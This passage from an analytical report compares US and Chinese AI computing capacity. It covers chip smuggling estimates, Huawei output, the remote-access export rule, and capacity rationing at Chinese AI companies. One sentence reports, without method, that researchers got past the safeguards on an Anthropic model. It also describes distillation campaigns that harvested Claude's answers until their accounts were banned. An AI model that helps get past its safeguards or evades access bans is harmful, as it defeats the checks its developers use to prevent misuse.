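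The choice of test also has a large effect. Using the GPT-5.2 experiment to track costs would suggest that competition maths had suddenly become much cheaper, while the cost of graduate-level science had hardly changed. Changes in profit margins and discounts further distort estimates based on prices.

A comparison between countries depends most on whether better chips account for the fall in cost. Nvidia's Rubin generation has 2.75 times the bandwidth of the B300. If the tenfold fall in the example came from a 2.75-fold improvement in chips and a 3.6-fold improvement in software, a follower that could copy the software but not buy the chips would get only the 3.6-fold improvement. Once the leader had replaced all its chips, its lead in instances would grow from 6-fold to 16.5-fold. The follower could run about 7 million instances instead of 2 million, but it could not yet provide the tutoring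 service.

Demand may also grow as costs fall. People who can afford one AI agent may soon want ten, and a service that seemed good enough last year may look poor beside one that uses a newer model. As long as demand for instances grows as fast as the cost of running them falls, the follower will remain short of computing capacity.

### Sustained throughput

Sustained throughput is the number of tokens per second that a country can generate for new work over a period of months. Distillation can't copy it, because stored answers help only when a task is much like one the stronger model has already done. Reviewing a company's latest accounts, finding a fault in a new program and interpreting the results of yesterday's experiment all require new computing.

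The alleged distillation campaigns collected far too few answers to serve a popular chatbot's users. Alibaba's peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to Anthropic, while ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users. That would give each Doubao user one answer from Claude about every 33 days. Anthropic could also cut off access by banning the accounts, which it did repeatedly, though new ones often replaced them.

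## How large the compute gap is and what could close it

The United States has roughly five to eight times as much AI computing capacity as China. The low end includes foreign chips that Chinese companies rent, while the high end counts only chips inside each country. Forecasts of chip production suggest that the gap will widen until at least 2028 unless China buys, smuggles or rents far more foreign hardware than it does now.

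### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate that counts chips by location, using customs records and domestic production figures. Of the world's AI compute since 2022, 72% had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, a gap of about sevenfold. This method counts chips in a Malaysian data centre as Malaysian even if a Chinese company uses them.

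Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* instead assigns chips to the companies that own them, wherever the chips are. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That share includes their data centres abroad but excludes chips belonging to other American owners. The count also leaves out smuggled chips, so it understates China's compute.

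ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts all the compute that Chinese companies can use. Its central estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of a world total of about 20 million.

| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
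| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

China's share can double depending on how chips are counted. A count by owner would include legal purchases and Chinese-made chips, which make up 7% of the world total. Adding smuggled chips, which are also in China, gives 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure by location. Adding rented chips gives 14%. If the United States has 72% of the world total (14.4 million of 20 million), it has about eight times as many chips as China by location and five times as many by use. The figure by use is rough, because Chinese companies rent some chips in the United States and American companies use many chips in other countries.

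ChinaTalk claims only that its total is right to within a factor of ten. A companion article estimated how many chips China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. A reader pointed to another possible check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI capacity at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if the speech meant 16-bit arithmetic, or 0.8 million if it meant 8-bit. ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China is 1.8 million. Federal Reserve staff (2026) warn that data on Chinese computing systems cover only verified systems, so totals based on such data are lower bounds.

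### How many chips reach China illegally

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate counts chips by location. The median would be about a third of all AI compute in China and roughly 3% of the world's.

The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from allegations in indictments and news reports, which cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It subtracts some for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scales the result up for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI guesses, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, that journalists and prosecutors have found about a quarter of the smuggling, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The second calculation multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips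 in China by the number each might sell in a year. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The first calculation gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

The two calculations draw on some of the same cases, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Two companies, the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. Prosecutors say that people at Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Reporters found far fewer chips in Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres than the company had imported, but that doesn't show where the missing ones went. If half of Supermicro's chips and none of Megaspeed's reached China, the alleged total would fall to about 100,000.

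Trade records give some independent support for large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted of AI servers as valuable as those in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100-equivalents would have reached China through Malaysia alone.

Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's range puts the total inside China between 1.7 and 3 million H100-equivalents. The American lead by location would then be between about ninefold and slightly under fivefold. China may not get full use of the smuggled chips. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them if it broke down, though other engineers might be able to.

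### What Huawei can make

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of what China can build with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, company disclosures and the availability of Huawei's chips. Moving cooling fans and parked cars in the images helped identify which buildings were operating. Huawei owns the chips, so they count as Chinese by both location and owner, although the images can't show who uses them. The site has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which Epoch AI describes as the world's largest for AI.

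Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, about four times as many. The average Nvidia chip also performs nearly seven times as well, at 3.9 H100-equivalents compared with 0.59 for Huawei. Huawei's total production would therefore be 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, the share reaches only 6%. These figures count chips by maker, so they don't directly show where the chips go or who uses them.

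Both countries have other chip suppliers. Huawei accounts for about 80% of the compute that Chinese chipmakers produce. The comparison leaves out Google's TPU chips on the American side. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than twice Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei's whole year.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, currently limits Huawei's output more than anything else. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up this stockpile in 2026. About 430,000 of Huawei's chips this year rely on the stockpile or on HBM smuggled in 2025. Another 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, and 240,000 use HBM made in China. The remaining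 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in larger quantities.

Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output, even though Epoch AI expects China's HBM production to grow very quickly. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, the compute Nvidia's chips provide per gigabyte of memory rises from 2.7 to 9 times that of Huawei's, so the overall gap falls only from nearly 200-fold to about 100-fold.

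Nvidia's chips improve faster partly because its manufacturer, TSMC, can fit about twice as many transistors into a given area as Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC. Nvidia can also put more silicon into each package. Huawei narrows the gap in memory bandwidth, where its output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

The 1% forecast leaves out chips with the slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's production this year. But adding 750,000 of them in 2028 would raise the forecast by only about 0.4 percentage points.

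Epoch AI also estimates what would happen if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese factories. This would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, still only 11% of Nvidia's. The calculation seems to assume that SMIC could make eleven times as many processors to match the memory, so it may overstate Huawei's output.

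### More optimistic forecasts for China

In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 if Chinese memory makers could process 2 million wafers a month by the end of that year and devoted 30% of them to HBM. That is 12 to 18% of the output Epoch AI forecasts for Nvidia in 2028, and Nvidia will probably make more by 2030.

A participant in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong discussion, was more optimistic about China. They expected it to be well behind in 2027, but gave it "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030. They thought that by then China might be able to make its own extreme ultraviolet machines, and that electricity shortages might hold back the United States more than China. The comment gives no figures for either claim. Epoch AI also doesn't expect China to make such machines until after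 2030, so the two forecasts don't really conflict about this decade.

Huawei also plans to make denser chips without those machines by bonding layers of processor circuits on top of each other, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips and doesn't plan to use the method in an AI chip until 2030. But one faulty layer ruins the whole stack. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of small phone chips work, about half of the two-layer stacks made from them would have two good layers. At the same rate of defects, only about 1% of two-layer stacks made from full-size AI chips would.

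Past forecasts suggest caution about both overestimating and underestimating China's progress. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman calculated in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips had grown by about 24% a year since 2017, compared with 13% for other chips. They thought the next generation of Chinese chips could reach parity if this continued, but warned that controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) might prevent it. Nvidia's Rubin instead has 5.5 times the bandwidth of Huawei's newest chip. They also reported a target of 400,000 Huawei chips for 2025 and warned that actual production might be lower, but Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 that year, many with foreign parts.

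### Buying American chips

Large imports could narrow the gap much faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that importing 3 million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the sale would add 3 million H100-equivalents to the roughly 2 million in China at the end of 2025. That addition would be more than three times Huawei's output for 2026. The chips would all count as Chinese whether compute is counted by location, owner or user.

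Nothing on that scale seems to have happened, and Chinese companies need Beijing's approval to buy H200s. The pause in official Nvidia exports had already made Huawei the largest source of AI compute in China by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

The American licence conditions are another obstacle. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* says that applicants must show that exports to China won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that chip production is limiting how quickly companies can add computing capacity, which makes this hard to show. An H200 for a Chinese customer uses memory and packaging that could be used in a chip for an American customer.

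Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips may not return even if both governments relax their rules. Geopolitechs argues that by then customers may be comfortable with Chinese suppliers and developers may be committed to Chinese software, which would effectively shut Nvidia out.

### Renting chips abroad

Foreign data centres provide over a third of the capacity in ChinaTalk's estimate. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this market developed. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best American chips, but renting them appeared to be legal. Companies then built data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to serve China, and these countries became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

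The figure is very uncertain because cloud providers don't publish how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk added up known projects, such as a cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and allowed for undiscovered ones. It doubted that Chinese developers could use the rented chips for large training runs, because communication over long distances is slow. A reader replied that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger problem than distance.

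An American rule in effect since 19 November 2026 could remove much of this capacity. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now controls access to chips as well as their shipment, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or with a Chinese parent, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It applies worldwide, to one data centre or to several that share work.

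The rule also covers chips that are already in place. Operators who were serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company and they file monthly reports.

If the rule ended all the rentals in ChinaTalk's estimate, the compute available to Chinese companies would fall by 36%, and the American lead by use would grow from fivefold to about eightfold. The actual effect will probably be smaller, because BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and companies can apply for an exclusion for systems that only make commercial recommendations, such as those on shopping sites.

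Small rentals also remain legal, and a cluster of 750 H100s is big enough to run a large model, though not to train a frontier one in a reasonable time. A Chinese company could rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold in each. But replacing a million H100-equivalents this way would require nearly 1,400 data centres, and BIS might decide that those running the same service were sharing work. Hiring a foreign company to do the work may not avoid the rule either. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also applies when the computing is for training or supplying models that go to Chinese companies.

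The legal basis for the US restriction on renting remote access to advanced AI chips may be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill that would give it wider powers over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed them. It now says its rules have prohibited these rentals since 2023.

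According to Gavekal Technologies' *Chips*, the rule's effect will depend on enforcement, and Beijing may accept some losses if the rule speeds up the switch to Chinese chips. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, also expects faster adoption of domestic chips. But higher demand won't immediately increase Huawei's chip output while memory remains scarce.

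### Electricity

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but its chips need more of it for each unit of computing. Horinger has 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Epoch AI projects that by early 2028 Horinger will have 74% more computing capacity but twice the power, which would make it less efficient on this measure.

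Even so, power matters less in China because there are far fewer chips to run. At Horinger's rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.8 gigawatts. Nvidia's would need about 25 gigawatts at OpenAI's rate, though that estimate is probably too high because the newest chips are more efficient. Some of Nvidia's chips will also go outside the United States.

A shortage of power in the United States could still narrow the gap by leaving American chips idle. Some chips always wait between sale and use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. If a six-month delay affected only American chips, the sevenfold lead by location would shrink to about fourfold. Chinese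 chips have to wait too, so the lead would shrink less than that.

### Why national totals can mislead

Many of America's AI chips do work that has little to do with frontier models. Some run systems that select advertisements or recommend videos, and others serve companies that rent computing from Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates how much compute, owned or rented, the five largest frontier developers used at the end of 2025.

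| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

The total is 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 43% of the 14.4 million in the United States, and the developers also use some chips abroad. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but DeepMind uses only part of it. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with other parts of the company.

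A government could put a much larger share of its chips into one project. If China pooled two-thirds of the compute its companies can use, as the AI Futures Project imagined, the project would have 1.9 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If it used only chips inside China, it would have 1.2 million, about as many as Anthropic had.

Making such a collection of chips work together would be difficult because they come from many manufacturers and belong to many companies, and some are smuggled. Chinese developers have reported building large clusters from domestic chips, but outsiders have trouble checking these claims. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* asks whether it is technically plausible that the delivery company Meituan trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

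Concentrating chips in one project also helps much more with building one strong model than with deploying AI widely. The central project could run more instances, but other Chinese users would have to give up the chips. Concentration wouldn't keep China level with the leading American company for long either. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI thinks similar growth is likely in 2026. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents, well over twice what ChinaTalk estimates all of China could use.

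American compute is also becoming more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their share rises from 20% to 40% in two and a half years because their compute grows a third faster than the world total. If that happens, the gap between the countries will become a better guide to the gap between their best developers.

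### What would narrow the gap by 2030

By 2030, nearly all the AI compute in the United States and China will come from chips made after 2025, so the size of the gap depends mainly on what each country makes, buys or rents from now on. The table is a rough illustration based on Epoch AI's production figures. It assumes that Nvidia produces 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 50 million in 2027 and 100 million a year from 2028 to 2030, with 72% going to the United States. It also assumes that China starts with 2 million H100-equivalents, that Huawei makes 80% of China's domestic supply, and that no chips wear out.

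| What happens in China | China's compute at the end of 2030 (million H100-equivalents) | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei makes about 1 million a year | 8 | 35-fold |
| Huawei's output jumps to 15 million by 2030 | 29 | 10-fold |
| Huawei makes 1 million a year, plus 10 million a year from 2028 using smuggled memory | 38 | 7-fold |
| Huawei makes 1 million a year, and China buys or rents 10% of Nvidia's output | 45 | 5-fold |
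| Huawei's output jumps, and China buys or rents 10% of Nvidia's output | 67 | 4-fold |

The second row uses the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range for 2030 and assumes that Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2029. Even with that much growth, the American lead would be larger than it is today, because most of the extra chips would arrive at the end of the decade. But the lead would be shrinking by then, since the United States would add less than four times as much compute as China in 2030.

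Access to foreign chips makes the largest difference in the table. A single sale of 3 million H200s would matter a great deal in 2026 but would hardly affect the totals in 2030, so China would need a steady share of Nvidia's growing output, whether through purchases, smuggling or rental. The 10% in the table comes out of the American share, so it reduces American compute as well as increasing China's.

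These figures probably understate the American lead, since they exclude Google's chips and hold Nvidia's output constant after 2028, even though worldwide sales of AI computing capacity have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. A shortage of electricity in the United States would shrink the lead. If the country could power only half its chips, each ratio in the table would halve, and the lead in the second row would fall to about fivefold.

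A war or blockade that stopped TSMC's production would also slow the growth of the American lead, because Nvidia depends on TSMC and Huawei now relies mostly on SMIC. But the disruption would seriously damage China's economy too. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

The gap in how many AI systems each country can run may be smaller or larger than these ratios. Huawei's disadvantage in 2028 is only about a third as large in memory bandwidth as in arithmetic. If that were still true in 2030, the tenfold lead in the second row would be closer to threefold for long conversations. But Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If most of that difference came from new American hardware, H100-equivalents may understate how quickly the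 United States is adding capacity for agents.

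## What chip shortages have done to Chinese AI companies

In 2026 Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all had more demand than their chips could serve, and they limited sign-ups, raised prices or did both. They still grew very quickly, and American companies were short of chips too. Z.ai's failure to release its next flagship model in November may be a more serious sign of weakness, although American defences against distillation seem to be partly responsible.

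### The Kimi K3 suspension

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 or 17 July 2026, depending on the source. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to ANI's *China's Moonshot AI Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions Amid Demand* (2026), but K3 ranked first for front-end programming on the ranking site Arena.

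On 19 July, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. It said that requests in the first 48 hours after Kimi K3's launch had far exceeded its projections and brought its chips close to their limit. TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) reports that Moonshot reserved its available computing for existing subscribers. The company promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added capacity. The Korea Times reported that many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models.

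Analysts disagreed about the cause. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute emphasised the scarcity of chips. He expected serving K3 to millions of people to cost Moonshot billions of dollars in chips and electricity, and said Chinese companies still struggled to make such chips in large numbers. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told AP that Moonshot clearly had too few chips for the surge in demand, but he thought the main reason was probably that the company hadn't foreseen K3's popularity.

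A bad forecast and a chip shortage may both have played a part. The forecast explains why Moonshot hit its limit without warning, while the shortage affects how long it stays there. A company that could rent several thousand more chips within days would have recovered quickly from the same mistake. The time Moonshot took to reopen fully would therefore be better evidence of a shortage than the suspension.

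Moonshot had some warning. Soon after releasing K2.5 in January, it had to tighten quotas for companies that pay by the token. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that some business customers offered spending commitments and prepayments worth tens of millions of dollars to get priority. That favours Fedasiuk's explanation, since Moonshot had customers willing to pay in advance and still ran short six months later.

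Some of the pressure came from Moonshot's own choices. At 4 bits per weight, K3's weights take up 1,400 GB, which would nearly fill the memory of ten of Huawei's 950DT chips, before counting the memory needed for users' conversations. Moonshot also launched K3 with its longest reasoning setting as the default and planned to add shorter ones later, so users who wanted a quick answer used far more computing than they needed.

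Moonshot's shortage doesn't show that every Chinese company was short of computing capacity. The day after Moonshot suspended subscriptions, Tencent extended a free trial of its Hy3 model until 5 August. Tencent's model was less in demand, and it may have been willing to lose money to attract users, but it evidently had some capacity to give away.

### DeepSeek's prices

DeepSeek had a similar problem after its first major success. In early February 2025 it stopped letting developers add credit to their accounts because it lacked capacity, and it didn't let them do so again for nearly three weeks, according to The Japan Times (2025). When DeepSeek launched its V4 models in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for the smaller V4-Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity". It expected the Pro price to fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems became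 available in large quantities later that year, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4-Pro*.

The price fell sooner than that, in May, when DeepSeek made a temporary 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent, at $0.87 per million output tokens. Analysts cited in Yicai's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* attributed the lower price to the model's design rather than a subsidy. They said that on very long texts, V4 needed 27% of the compute and 10% of the cache memory that its predecessor did.

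In August DeepSeek raised the price of V4-Pro to $3.96 per million output tokens at busy times and half that at quiet times (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). The discounted price of $0.87 was a quarter of the April price, which must have been about $3.48, so the busy-time price is now higher than it was before the discount.

The steepest increase was for cached input, the text a model has already processed and stored. Its price rose twelvefold at busy times, from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan per million tokens, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). AI agents use a lot of cached text. The median step that Zhu and colleagues recorded for coding agents would have cost about 0.1 US cents at the earlier rates listed in GMI Cloud's *DeepSeek V4 Pro steps out of preview*. It costs about 0.7 cents at the new busy-time rates, and cached input accounts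 for over 70% of that.

DeepSeek may have raised the price to earn more from its heaviest users, but the increase also fits a shortage of memory, which stores the cache and is a particular bottleneck for Chinese chipmakers. Yicai reported in May that high-bandwidth memory had become more than six times as expensive in six months.

DeepSeek said it was changing its prices to allocate resources more reasonably, and the lower rate for quiet hours encourages customers to move work to those times. But even that rate is 2.3 times the old price. Crowding during the working day alone would not explain a price increase at night. Either DeepSeek was short of chips around the clock or it wanted more revenue. The second explanation is plausible because it was raising a large amount of money and preparing to list its shares.

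Xu (2026), *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*, reports that DeepSeek attributed several outages in 2026 to an imbalance between the supply of computing and demand for it, and to systems that weren't resilient enough. More chips might have prevented some of those outages, but better engineering might have too.

### Z.ai's limits and its Chinese chips

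Z.ai, also called Zhipu, started rationing in January, when it cut new subscriptions to its programming assistant to 20% of the usual daily number, according to Bloomberg's *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars*. In February it apologised for the slow rollout of its GLM-5 model. Subscribers on the most expensive plan got full access first, and others could apply for refunds.

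Zhipu's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* says that demand for computing had exceeded supply since February 2026. By the time it reported, the company had raised subscription prices by 30% and API prices by 83%. It told investors that customers' willingness to pay more proved the value of its technology. A listed company has an obvious reason to describe a shortage that way, but the price rises are good evidence that it had more demand than it could easily serve.

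Z.ai's position had improved by August. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the company said it had opened the programming plan to everyone and was processing over 40 times as many tokens as at the start of the year. It was running models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips and had cut the cost per token by 80%. The main technical difficulty was the chips' limited memory capacity and bandwidth, which made very long texts especially hard to handle. Z.ai's engineers rewrote the serving software with help from the company's own model and tripled the system's performance on the same hardware.

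The 80% figure probably doesn't apply to everything Z.ai runs. The average price of using its models through the programming interface roughly doubled over the same period. If the cost per token had also fallen by 80% everywhere, the gross margin on that part of the business would have risen from about 19% in 2025 to above 90%. Z.ai reported 24.6% for the first half of 2026. Perhaps the savings came late in the period, or the Chinese chips handled only part of the computing.

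Even so, the announcement is the best evidence that a Chinese company can serve customers despite a shortage of foreign chips. Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai offered it anonymously on two developer platforms, where it processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. If all 100,000 chips worked on this, each handled about 1,200 tokens per second, which is believable for a model that uses only 18 billion parameters per token. It is much less clear that the same chips could serve a model as large as K3 equally well.

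The extra capacity may not be enough for long. Three unnamed people quoted by Liu and Osawa in *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* said Z.ai is considering designing its own chip because computing power is becoming a tighter constraint.

### Rationing in the United States

American companies have far more chips than Chinese companies but still run short. As CNAS reported, chip production limits how quickly they can add capacity. The South China Morning Post describes a global computing shortage that has raised the prices of the most advanced models. Companies also ration computing by capping each customer's use. The blog Devtake (2026) mentions anger about such limits at Anthropic and OpenAI in the spring of 2026, but it gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of how severe they were.

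Some American restrictions applied to AI models rather than chips, so customers who couldn't get access to those models were not necessarily waiting for hardware. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the US government temporarily put export controls on two Anthropic models after researchers got past the safeguards on one of them, and told OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to selected partners at first.

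A company that rations access has more demand than capacity at its current prices, which can happen to a company of any size. A company with ten times the chips of another and eleven times the demand may have to turn away at least as large a share of its customers, while serving far more people. Judging whether the shortage puts China at a strategic disadvantage would require knowing how much work each country's companies turned away and how valuable it was, which the companies have not published.

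People who have visited Chinese AI developers report that the chip shortage is holding them back. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on a ten-day trip that included Moonshot's headquarters, reaches that conclusion and cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. Developers' complaints are useful evidence of what they find hardest, but AI companies nearly everywhere would like more chips. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that compute was over half of spending at Anthropic and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

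### Revenue and token volumes

The revenue gap is larger than most estimates of the compute gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to an October 2026 report by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* estimates that the two American companies were taking in $105 billion a year by August.

Another comparison puts the Chinese share at only about 1%. *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic*, an article from the investment company Evli, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had revenues of around a billion dollars. Epoch AI covers more companies and includes their indirect revenue from cloud services and advertising, which probably explains much of the difference.

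Low revenue doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese companies run few instances, because their prices are so low. Anthropic's Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek's new busy-time price is $3.96. At those prices, DeepSeek would earn about 8 cents for every dollar Anthropic earned from the same amount of output. Chinese companies also give away a lot of use. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* says the Chinese market relies on free or cheap services to attract customers, while companies elsewhere depend more on subscriptions and direct payments.

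China looks much better by token counts on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Chinese models' share of tokens there rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Evli. That share is a poor guide to the whole market because it excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Daily token totals are even harder to interpret. *750,000 Chips, 140 Trillion Tokens*, a post on a developers' site, puts current demand at 140 trillion tokens a day and calculates that 750,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips could supply only 61% of that, even running nonstop. The shortfall may be less alarming than it appears, because tokens read from a cache take less work than newly written ones. In the median coding step that Zhu and colleagues recorded, 99% of the tokens came from the cache. As agents become popular, a total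 that includes cached tokens may rise much faster than the number of chips needed.

Comparing the two countries properly would require their companies to report output, new input and cached input tokens separately. The current revenue figures probably exaggerate the American lead in running AI, while OpenRouter's figures understate it.

In Heim's account, a company with fewer paying users has less money for its next chips, and the Chinese companies' low prices worsen the problem. Z.ai lost 2.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 on revenue of 954 million. Investors can cover such losses for years, as they have at American companies, so low revenue makes it harder to buy chips but doesn't set a fixed limit.

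### Chinese models on other countries' chips

A developer that can't serve everyone can publish its model's weights and let other companies run it. Once Moonshot publishes K3's weights, an American cloud company can download them, run the model on its own chips and charge customers. Kyle Chan told Scientific American (*China's open AI strategy is changing the race*) that publishing the weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have paid for. He expected large platforms such as Databricks to offer K3. Nvidia has put DeepSeek's V4-Pro on its own platform (NVIDIA, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, 2026).

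A small but growing share of American businesses pays for such services. Among customers of the payments company Ramp that paid for any AI, the share paying platforms that serve open-weight models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Those platforms also offer models from other countries, so the share using Chinese models is probably smaller.

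The customer pays the cloud company and gets a cheaper model and more control over its data. The Chinese developer gains users and influence but may earn nothing from them unless its licence requires a fee. *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* describes earning money from open models as the main difficulty for Chinese developers. Moonshot can still sell its own subscriptions and access, but it competes with companies that have more chips and paid nothing to develop the model.

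A country's capacity to run AI systems depends on where the chips are and who controls them. A copy of Moonshot's K3 running in Virginia serves an American host's customers, and Moonshot can't reassign it to Chinese research or industry. If relations between the United States and China broke down, the US government might order American hosts to stop offering the model, or let them keep using it without Moonshot's permission. China does gain indirectly, because serving foreign customers abroad leaves more of China's chips free for other users.

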